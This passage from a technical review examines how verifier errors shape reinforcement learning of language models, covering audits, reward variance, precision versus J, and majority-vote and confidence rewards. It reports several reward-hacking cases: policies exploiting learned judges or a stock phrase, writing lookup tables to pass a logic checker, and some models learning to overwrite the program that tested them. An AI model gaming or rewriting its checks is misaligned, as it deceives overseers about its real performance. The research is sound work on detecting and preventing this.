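Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted responses to establish which are really correct, then lower the probability of the errors they find. This correction alone could also lower the probability of correct responses, because they often share wording and methods with the errors. The researchers therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. If total acceptance keeps growing at its normal rate while accepted errors lose probability, correct responses must gain what the errors lose.

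The mathematical guarantee holds only if the audit covers all the errors the policy makes and the correction is stronger than the incentive created by the flawed reward. In practice, partial audits can work if the audited errors resemble the unaudited ones.

The team tested this with Qwen2-0.5B on a task of replacing digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. The team first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% copied hints and 40% responses that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% of responses were correct when the team audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them.

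The test favours audits because there was one obvious way to cheat and every example of it looked much the same. If a policy made many unrelated errors, auditing a quarter of its responses would teach it less about the errors in the rest.

Audits could also be used more simply, to withdraw the reward from any error they find. If a quarter of responses were audited, an error the verifier accepted would earn 0.75 on average, while a correct answer would earn 1. Egashira and colleagues' unreliable triggers work in much the same way, and in their experiment a 20% chance of rejection was enough to prevent a full collapse. This suggests that even a simple audit could help, though the two experiments differ too much to show which method is better.

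### Exploitation of real verifiers

Researchers planted the errors in the experiments so far, but policies also find weaknesses in learned judges that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues trained policies with a rule-based checker and with a generative judge fine-tuned for the task. The policy exploited the judge, and Gupta and Joshi report that the judge's reward diverged from the oracle reward at around step 450. The policy didn't exploit the rule-based checker, but the checker rejected some correct answers, which limited how far accuracy could rise. A discriminative verifier also resisted exploitation. The generative judge's failure was hard to foresee because model-based verifiers had done better than rules on a fixed set of answers.

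If a judge wrongly accepts superficial text, a policy can learn to write little else. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the same stock phrase. In another experiment, by Li and colleagues, training on the MATH benchmark collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly within about 170 steps. They then retrained the judge to resist the triggers they had found, which prevented the collapses, but a new search found other triggers that worked between 9% and 31% of the time.

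A model can take a while to discover the verifier's mistakes, so a short run may look safe. In a study of judges with deliberately added biases, policies began to exploit the biases after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited two of the eight.

Models can also exploit checkers that follow fixed rules if the checkers test only part of the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies puzzles in which a model sees labelled examples and has to write a rule that explains them. On the project's public results page, *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, the sample rule is that plants with purple leaves are toxic. The checker tests only whether the rule labels each example correctly, so a model can pass by listing the plants and stating whether each is toxic. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

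Helff and colleagues detect the shortcut by renaming the objects and checking the same answer again, since an answer that states a general rule still works after the renaming and one that lists object names fails. They found shortcuts in models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, and none in models trained without it, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The two groups differ in many other ways, so the team's controlled training runs are better evidence that the reward was the cause. With the ordinary checker, the reward began to exceed true performance at about step 250, and the gap reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renaming test built into the checker, the gap stayed near zero.

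Unit tests gave a much milder result in Zhang's experiment. A model trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than one trained with the far larger set because the original tests were more lenient. The two models did almost equally well on new tasks. The extra reward also overstates the number of bugs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger test set and found that only about 48% were really wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests.

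The policy could have exploited these false positives. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program was a false positive, so the entire positive advantage went to those programs. But false positives' share of the rewards didn't grow, even in new runs of 800 steps with two of the models, although a moderate rise could have gone undetected in one of them. Training had selected mistakes the models already made rather than teaching them a new way to exploit the tests. When Zhang sampled the untrained models on 11 recurring errors, the wrong output was at least as common among their false positives as among those of the trained models for nine of the errors.

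The difference from "python" may be the number of tasks on which the same mistake earns a reward. That one keyword earned a reward on every arithmetic problem, so each success made the next more likely. A particular bug passes the tests for one task but is useless on others. In the largest group of repeated errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had little to turn into a general habit. A more capable model, or one trained for longer, could still find an exploit that works across tasks.

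Errors that stay with particular tasks are also easier to find in advance. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the larger set. This measure predicted which tasks would reward false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the false positives.

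### Does structure matter more than rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of verifier errors matters more than their rate. By structure they mainly mean whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. Egashira and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this conclusion. They found that phrases with almost the same starting error rate led to final accuracies of 68% and 2%. The comparison of real verifiers also supports the conclusion, but more weakly, because a judge for mathematics, a logic checker and a set of unit tests differ in much more than the structure of their errors.

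The error rate still matters when the structure of the errors stays the same. Training collapsed when the "python" trigger worked 100% of the time but was nearly normal when it worked 50% of the time, and wrong labels did more harm as their share increased. In Gupta and Joshi's account, the structure of the errors determines the kind of outcome, and the rate determines how much accuracy is lost within it.

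Whether a verifier's error can be exploited, and how much harm it does, also depends on the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Khalifa and colleagues in which the policy could overwrite the program that tested it. Two of eight models learned to do so from reinforcement learning alone. In a further test, six models were first trained on examples, 1.2% of which contained such cheating. Two of them, both Qwen models, then began to cheat within 100 steps and lost their true performance, while Llama-3.1-8B and the others cheated little or not at all. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own responses, both at the start and at the end of training.

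## Does a more accurate verifier train a better model?

A more accurate verifier usually trains a better model, but the improvement is often much smaller than the gain in accuracy. In three studies of reasoning training, verifiers that corrected many of a rule checker's mistakes raised the trained models' scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points. A model can learn more slowly from a reward that ranks every answer correctly than from a flawed one, because training also needs the rewards to differ among the answers the model writes.

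### Early doubts about accuracy

Researchers first noticed the problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model gives each answer a score. The reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, whereas a verifier's reward accuracy is the share of single answers it judges correctly.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on preference data with different fractions of the labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes. The team measured what share of a policy's possible improvement remained when a substitute replaced the true reward. The rank correlation between this share and the substitute's accuracy was 0.61 with PPO and 0.75 with best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers and leaves the policy unchanged.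 Accuracy was a useful guide, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They found this when training small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions. The evidence is weak, because they used one dataset and scored the policies with three other reward models that were only 70% to 78% accurate. The most accurate reward models used in training were about as accurate as the scoring models, so scoring errors could have produced the result. On two of the three tasks, the reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one did, a finding that anticipated later work.

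### Why a correct ranking can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explained how accuracy and teaching can come apart. Their key quantity is the reward variance, which they define for one prompt x, one policy π and one reward model r:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

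Here r̄ is the policy's mean reward on the prompt, and y and y′ are two answers drawn independently from the policy. The last expression shows that the variance measures how far apart the rewards of two typical answers are, while accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward.

Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | How often the policy gives it | True quality | Narrow reward model | Wide reward model |
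|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Worst | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | 40% | Middle | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| C | 10% | Best | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The narrow model ranks all three pairs correctly, but its reward variance is only 0.000044. The wide model wrongly puts A above B, so its accuracy is 67%, and its variance is 0.0825, almost 1,900 times larger. In the simplest form of policy gradient training, each answer has its own adjustable score, which changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the distance of its reward from the mean. For C, the best answer, this rate is 0.1 × 0.014 = 0.0014 with the narrow model and 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 with the wide one, so C's score rises 61 times faster with the less accurate model.

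Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), so a thousandfold reduction in V makes this minimum ten times longer. The bound applies to raising either the reward model's score or the true reward. Low variance makes the gradient small, and they show that the gradient also can't grow quickly once training begins.

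According to a second theorem, for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, and an almost completely inaccurate one that produces it quickly. The inaccurate model in the proof gives one really good answer a much higher reward than all the others and ranks most of the rest wrongly. The policy improves quickly because the model correctly ranks that answer above the others, and the errors in the rest of the ranking don't help.

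A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. A policy learns very little from a reward model that distinguishes only between two answers the policy almost never gives, even if another policy would learn very well from it. The last two theorems assume that every answer has its own adjustable score, and all three assume exact gradients and tiny steps. None of them implies that high accuracy is harmful. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train policies well and others train them badly.

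### Reward variance in experiments

To test the theory, the team trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on general requests. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. The team also trained five reward models on preference pairs, some from the policy's own answers and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models. Finally, they compressed the true reward, which kept its ranking of answers but reduced the differences between their scores. The table shows three of the five reward models, plus the true reward and its compressed version, which are both perfectly accurate. All are on a common scale.

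| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward. This advantage disappeared with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

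After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models. The negative correlation also reflects the inclusion of a perfectly accurate reward with unusually low variance, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ with another selection of reward models.

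A second experiment used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama models, and the reward model that worked best varied with the model being trained. The least accurate of the four had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in its own reward, but not the highest true reward. High variance speeds up training toward the reward model's own reward, whether or not the true reward also rises.

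### How much carries over to GRPO?

The Pythia runs used RLOO, which subtracts an average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide, so multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same number has no effect. In the example with three answers, the standard deviation is 0.0066 for the narrow model and 0.287 for the wide one. In a large group, dividing by it makes C's advantage 2.11 with the narrow model and 2.96 with the wide one, which reduces the difference in C's advantage from 61-fold to 1.4-fold.

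Dividing by the standard deviation can also make accuracy more important. C is missing from 43% of groups of eight. In those groups, the narrow model correctly favours B over A, while the wide model favours A, and GRPO scales both preferences up to full-sized updates. Without the division, the wide model's mistake would have little effect compared with its strong push towards C in the other groups.

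GRPO corrects for the small scale of the narrow model's rewards, but not for noise that makes it hard to tell the answers apart. If a judge's score for the same answer varies by 0.01 from one reading to the next, that variation is as large as the real difference between A and B, and GRPO's division enlarges both equally.

Razin and colleagues used GRPO to repeat their experiment with public reward models, and report that the implications of their theory still hold. This result supports the claim that different policies need different reward models. It is weaker evidence that a policy would still learn slowly from a compressed reward, because GRPO removes much of the effect of compression.

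### When a perfect verifier teaches nothing

Most verifiers in reasoning training give a reward of 1 or 0. If they reward a share p of the policy's answers, the mean reward is p. The mean of the squared rewards is also p, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, so the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

With a perfect verifier, p is the policy's success rate. The reward variance peaks at 0.25 when half of the answers are correct and is zero when all are correct or all are wrong. GRPO makes no update in those last two cases.

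The table shows how this affects training on one problem with a perfect verifier. The last two columns give the average push towards correct answers as a percentage of the push at a 50% success rate.

| Success rate | Reward variance | Groups of eight with no update | Push without division | Push with GRPO, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 92% | 4% | 6% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 43% | 36% | 45% |
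| 50% | 0.25 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

These figures come from the formulas, not from training runs. At a 1% success rate, GRPO's push is 6% of its maximum with eight rollouts and would be 20% in very large groups. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards helps less with eight rollouts because most groups contain no correct answer. Choosing problems of suitable difficulty can therefore matter as much as improving the verifier.

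Variation in the reward helps only when it follows correctness, though. A coin toss has the largest variance a reward of 0 or 1 can have, but it contains no information about correctness. The covariance between the reward and correctness measures the useful part of the variation. If errors are random and the success rate is s, this covariance is J·s(1 − s), so it is small when the verifier has a low J or the problem is too easy or too hard. This fits the Pythia result that variance and accuracy together predicted progress better than either did alone.

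Gupta and Joshi describe one way to learn from groups in which every answer is wrong. Their method uses a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, as a second reward in those groups only. When the same reward model supplied the whole reward, the policy exploited it, and one small model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 31%. Limiting the reward model to the failed groups avoided this.

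### What better verifiers gained

Gupta and Joshi report three attempts to improve on rule checkers.

| Change to the verifier | Gain in points | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TinyV, with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecks answers the rule rejects | 2.6 to 2.8 | 6% more time per step |
| xVerify replaces the rule checker Math-Verify | 0.8 | Not given |
| A hybrid verifier applies a rule first and then a model | 2.3 | 25.7% more training time |

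xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying a fixed set of answers, so a gain of 0.8 points looks disappointing. The survey offers a clue in its account of the same study. Policies trained with Math-Verify learned to put their answers in a box, which the checker could read. The rule probably made fewer errors on these answers than it had on the fixed set, leaving xVerify fewer mistakes to correct. The theory of random errors also predicts that false negatives mostly slow learning.

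A better verifier may help more in domains such as general science, where rules reject more correct answers. The gains in the table are small enough that variation between runs could explain part of them. TinyV's false-positive rate is unknown, so its gain doesn't show that accepting more answers is safe.

The differences between judging models are much larger. In *VerifyBench* (Yan and colleagues, 2026), training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

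Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs with two other Qwen3 models as judges. The judge read a program and a test, then predicted whether the program would pass without running it. The reward was the share of tests the judge expected the program to pass. The policy started at 48.7%, and these are its best scores on the real tests:

| Source of the reward | Best score | Share of the clean gain |
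|---|---|---|
| Real unit tests | 90.0% | 100% |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 87.1% | 93% |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 70.4% | 53% |

The larger judge was about 85% accurate and the smaller one about 70%. Both recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller judge passed many more incorrect programs. The policy trained with the smaller judge earned a higher reward in training than the other policy, peaked by step 39 and finished at 65.2%. The researchers made only one run with each judge, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the 17-point gap between the policies is unlikely to be due to chance.

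The 81% in *VerifyBench* is also not a universal threshold, since training with the smaller judge, which was about 70% accurate, still raised the policy's score by 22 points. Part of that gain may have come from learning to finish and format answers. The error rate alone doesn't explain the loss either. When the same team reversed the real test results for 30% of groups at random, the policy's best score fell by only 2 points, compared with 20 points under a judge that was wrong about as often. Flipping whole groups is an especially mild kind of error, but the judge also probably favoured particular kinds of wrong program, which training could reinforce.

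### Precision or J?

A verifier's precision is the share of rewarded answers that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it rewards. An earlier version of the paper by Plesner and colleagues advised developers to increase precision even if recall fell. Gupta and Joshi contrast this with advice from Rad and colleagues to maximize J instead of precision alone.

The current version of the first paper says that its data do not establish a general preference for precision. The two judges differed in accuracy as well as precision, and the researchers measured each judge on answers from the policy it had trained. A judge that trains a better policy is therefore measured on a larger share of correct answers, which raises its precision even if its error rates stay the same.

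If s is the policy's success rate, ρ₊ the false-positive rate and ρ₋ the false-negative rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{s(1-\rho_-)}{s(1-\rho_-)+(1-s)\rho_+}$$

Consider a verifier that rewards 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Its J stays at 0.8 however often the policy succeeds, but its precision rises with the policy's success rate. Precision is 50% when the policy succeeds 10% of the time, 90% when it succeeds half the time, and 99% when it succeeds 90% of the time.

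Choosing a verifier by precision alone can also favour one that hardly rewards anything. A strict verifier that accepts 10% of correct answers and no wrong ones has a precision of 100% but a J of only 0.1. A looser one that accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones has a J of 0.9, but when the policy succeeds 5% of the time, half of its rewards go to wrong answers. Even so, at that success rate and in a large group, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is 3.07 with the looser verifier and 1.42 with the strict one, so J is the better measure for choosing between them.

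Precision deserves more weight when two verifiers have a similar J and the policy is weak, because false positives then outnumber the few correct rewards. It also matters more when the verifier selects an answer instead of training a model. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the best achievable accuracy with many attempts depends on how many correct answers a verifier accepts when it accepts almost no wrong ones.

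Neither measure protects against exploitation. The verifier that accepted any response containing "python" began with high precision and a J close to 1, yet it ruined the policy. J is a sensible way to choose between verifiers whose errors look random, but a developer should also search for wrong answers that earn a reward on many problems, since one such weakness can outweigh a large advantage in J.

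### What to measure, and when

During training, a verifier scores only the current policy's answers, so its accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading. In the Pythia experiment, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback answers (76.2%) and the least accurate on the policy's own answers (58.7%). Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

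Wen and colleagues found less benefit from testing on the policy's own answers. This raised the correlation between accuracy and the result of PPO training from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered it for best-of-n sampling from 0.75 to 0.64. Collecting more answers per prompt helped more consistently. The two studies may differ because of how they made their reward models. Flipping labels at random makes a reward model worse everywhere, so almost any test set can reveal the damage. Training on different sources of answers makes it more accurate on some kinds of answers than on others, so a test set reveals the weaknesses only if it includes the kinds the model judges badly.

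A verifier's accuracy can also change during training, so a test done beforehand can go out of date. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a study that rewarded medical answers for meeting a list of criteria. Under a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. Under a strong judge, the share showed no such trend. The survey treats growing error as a hypothesis for verifiers that compare an answer with a reference, because most of the evidence comes from other kinds of verifier.

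Measuring errors at the start and end of training, as the survey advises, therefore requires a trusted check of a sample of the policy's answers. A study should report both error rates, or J with a confidence interval. With 400 correct and 400 wrong answers and both error rates at 10%, the 95% interval for J is about ±0.04. If only 5% of the policy's answers are correct, a random sample of 800 contains about 40 correct ones and the interval widens to about ±0.10, so a study of a weak policy needs a larger sample for the same precision.

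Gupta and Joshi also ask studies to report the oracle reward alongside the training reward, both the final and best scores, both pass@1 and pass@k, and the variation between seeds. They endorse Shao and colleagues' advice to use spurious rewards as controls and test several model families, and they also recommend benchmarks newer than the model. A study should also name the version and settings of the verifier and of the software that grades the final test. Answer extraction alone can change scores on mathematics problems by up to 10 points, several times the gain from any of the improved rule checkers. The theory of reward variance suggests also recording the share of groups in which every answer receives the same reward, which is easy to do.

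## Can the model's own agreement or confidence replace a verifier?

An answer key, a set of tests or a separate judge costs money, and for many questions nobody has the answer. Several teams have therefore computed the reward from the agreement among the policy's own rollouts or from its confidence in its outputs. These rewards can work almost as well as an answer key in short runs, but in long runs the policy's answers tend to become more consistent and less accurate.

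### Reward by majority vote

The best-known method is test-time reinforcement learning (*TTRL*; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains a policy on a benchmark's questions without using their answers. For each question, the policy generates 64 responses and a program extracts the final answers. The most common answer becomes the label, even if far fewer than half of the responses give it. Responses that match the label get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, and GRPO trains the policy on 32 of the 64. Each time the question comes up, a new set of responses determines the label, so it can change during training.

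The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training on each benchmark. GPQA is the set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
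| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

When rewarded for matching its own majority vote, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 almost as fast as when trained on the same questions with their true answers. (In Shao and colleagues' comparison, which used separate training problems, majority voting also came within 2 points of correct rewards.) After training, a single response was right more often than the untrained model's majority vote over 64 responses. The accuracy of the initial vote therefore doesn't limit the model's accuracy, because the votes improve as the policy does.

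Some of the gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers. A response that never reaches an answer can't match the majority, so training on the majority vote rewards finishing whether or not the label is right. Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. The untrained model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of those in the middle level, so difficulty alone doesn't explain its failures. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2%.

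Contamination may also contribute. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete many MATH-500 and AIME 2024 problems from memory, so its majority answer may be recalled. That would not explain Llama's 15-point gain on MATH-500.

### Reward by confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, dispensed with the final answer altogether. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a response for its *self-certainty*. At every token, the policy assigns a probability to each entry in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being all equal and averages the result over the response:

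$$u(o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_i) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_i(j)\big)$$

Here |o| is the number of tokens in the response, |V| is the vocabulary size, U gives every token the same probability, and p_i is the policy's distribution at position i. With a two-token vocabulary, a 50–50 split scores 0, a 90–10 split scores 0.51, and a 99–1 split scores 1.61. GRPO uses this score as the reward.

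Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with seven rollouts per problem. They tested it on school word problems (GSM8K), MATH-500, writing programs (LiveCodeBench) and predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O).

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
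| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty led to slightly lower scores in mathematics than rewarding correct answers, but higher scores in code, although none of these runs trained on code. The researchers attribute the code result to rewarding the whole response instead of only its last line. The 2.4-point gap on MATH-500 could be due to chance, because the score is based on one answer to each of 500 problems.

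The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 9.0% to 53.0% on MATH-500. But before training it scored only 0.2% on school word problems and mostly produced repetitive text, so much of that rise must come from learning to write coherent answers.

### High reward accuracy, wrong direction

Majority voting worked on AIME 2024 even though the vote was usually wrong. When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B there, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. This is because a wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 if it differs from the label, even when the label is also wrong, which they call a "lucky hit". Few wrong answers matched a wrong label because the untrained model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of them. The researchers give this as a main reason the method still works on questions that are too hard for the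 vote.

The model solved only about 13% of these problems, so rejecting every answer would have been about 87% accurate, only about five points below the 92%.

An invented example shows how accurate rewards can still mislead. Suppose a policy gives 16 answers to a problem. One wrong answer appears three times, the right answer appears once, and the other twelve answers are all wrong and all different. The vote picks the wrong answer that appears three times. The three matching answers get a reward they don't deserve, the right answer is denied one it does, and the other twelve correctly get nothing. So 12 of the 16 rewards, or 75%, are accurate. But the vote rewards none of the correct answers and 3 of the 15 wrong ones, so

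$$J = \frac{0}{1} - \frac{3}{15} = -0.2$$

and a negative J means that training pushes the policy away from the right answer. In GRPO, the three matching answers each get an advantage of +2.08. The right answer gets −0.48, exactly the same as the twelve stray mistakes. If the leading wrong answer appeared only twice and the right one still once, with thirteen stray mistakes, reward accuracy would rise to 81%, and J would still be negative.

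J is 1 on a problem whose majority label is correct. If the label is wrong, J is below zero, as with a wrong answer key, however many stray mistakes the vote rejects. Label accuracy is therefore the share of problems on which the reward favors correct answers, while reward accuracy mostly reflects how scattered the mistakes are. On AIME 2024, the reward initially favored wrong answers on 63% of the problems. Pooling the answers across problems hides this. If 13% of all answers were correct and 8% of the rewards were wrong, the pooled J was between 0.4 and 0.9.

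Lucky hits can't fully explain why the policy improved, because they reward a correct answer no more than a stray mistake. A likelier explanation is that training on the 37% of problems with correct labels taught the policy methods that also helped on other problems, while the wrong labels each rewarded a different mistake and so reinforced less that was common across problems. Yang and colleagues found this kind of spillover from correctly labelled problems when they studied wrong answer keys. Learning to finish answers would have helped too.

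Taking more votes corrects only some of the wrong labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error. The policy's most probable answer may be wrong, or it may be right but lose the vote by chance. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, and many different answers the rest of the time. That wrong answer gets more votes than the right one in about 23% of groups of 16 samples and 11% of groups of 64. If the two percentages were swapped, taking more votes would make the wrong answer more likely to win.

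### What happens in longer runs

Several members of the TTRL team later tested how long such training can continue. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training on majority-vote answers at first matched or beat training on the true answers, but then benchmark scores fell while the policy's reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy in one such run dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

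The team varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts across five kinds of self-generated reward. Performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

To explain the pattern, He and colleagues analyse what the vote does to one problem. Let p be the share of responses that give the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the KL penalty. If training found the best possible policy for the current label, the share would become

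$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

which multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1 and a starting share of 30%, three such rounds give 54%, 76% and 90%. Real updates go only part of the way each time. But if the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its share, the policy ends up giving that answer every time, whether it is right or wrong. He and colleagues call this *sharpening*, and they argue that confidence-based rewards work in the same way.

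A test on individual problems supports this. The team trained the model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confidence. In 22 cases, training made the model more certain without changing whether its top answer was right. Two problems went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong.

Sharpening also makes the fall in reward accuracy from 0.80 to 0.48 harder to interpret. When a problem has a wrong label and the model's answers are scattered, most of them don't match the label and correctly get no reward. Once the answers converge on the label, nearly all of them are wrongly rewarded. Reward accuracy therefore moves towards label accuracy even if no label changes. If 48% of the labels had been right throughout, this alone could explain the whole fall. The declining benchmark scores are better evidence that the policy got worse.

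The theorem also doesn't explain the worst collapses. If majority answers never changed, every problem that started with a correct label would end with the model always answering it correctly. But with Qwen2.5-1.5B, reward accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 200, so wrong answers must have replaced correct ones as the majority. One possible explanation is that the policy learned to give the same answer to every question, which would win every vote. That answer would be an exploitable false positive, like the word "python" in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task.

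Other rewards computed from the model's own outputs failed in ways that follow from their formulas. Using the product of all token probabilities as the reward favours short responses, because every extra token lowers the product, so the policy's answers became too brief. Rewarding low average entropy favours predictable text, so the policy began to repeat itself. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

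Gupta and Joshi describe conflicting results on self-certainty. In the original study, the policy exploited a frozen copy of the scorer near step 100, but a scorer that changed with the policy resisted exploitation for 150 steps. In other teams' longer runs, training collapsed even with the changing scorer. A scorer that changes with the policy may be harder to exploit at first, but it doesn't prevent collapse in longer training.

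Average scores can also hide damage. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, majority-vote training maintained or raised pass@1 across three models, but the models stopped solving 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%.

### Why small training sets seem safe

The TTRL gains and the later collapses are compatible, because He and colleagues found that stability depends on the size of the training set. They trained for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Runs with 128 problems or fewer remained stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The pattern held across three random seeds at the sizes they repeated. AIME has 30 problems a year, well inside the stable range. MATH-500 is close in size to the 512-problem set, on which training collapsed, but Zuo and colleagues made only 10 passes through it, compared with almost 40 in the 512-problem runs.

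He and colleagues suggest that a policy can fit a few dozen answers with small, local changes, whereas learning to agree with itself on thousands of problems changes its general behaviour. The policy trained on 32 problems stayed closer to the original model, which fits this explanation. In a more extreme test, they chose 32 problems on which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, no majority label was correct, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC had risen.

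This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on a small set without answers, but it weakens the case that the vote supplies information about correctness. If scores rise when every label is wrong, some of the gain from majority voting must come from something other than that information, as with the spurious rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

### Separating noise, dependence and skew

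Rewards a model gives itself differ from a noisy answer key in more than their error rate. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measure three properties separately in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*. The first is noise, the average distance between each reward and the true one. The second is how closely the reward follows the policy's own judgement, calculated as one minus the average distance between the reward used and the one the policy alone would have given. The third is skew, the ratio of false negatives to false positives compared with the ratio random flips would produce.

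In the example with 16 answers, noise is 0.25. Dependence on the policy is 1, its maximum, because the policy's vote is the reward. There is one false negative and three false positives. Random flips would give one false negative for every 15 false positives, since 15 of the answers are wrong, so by this measure false negatives are overrepresented.

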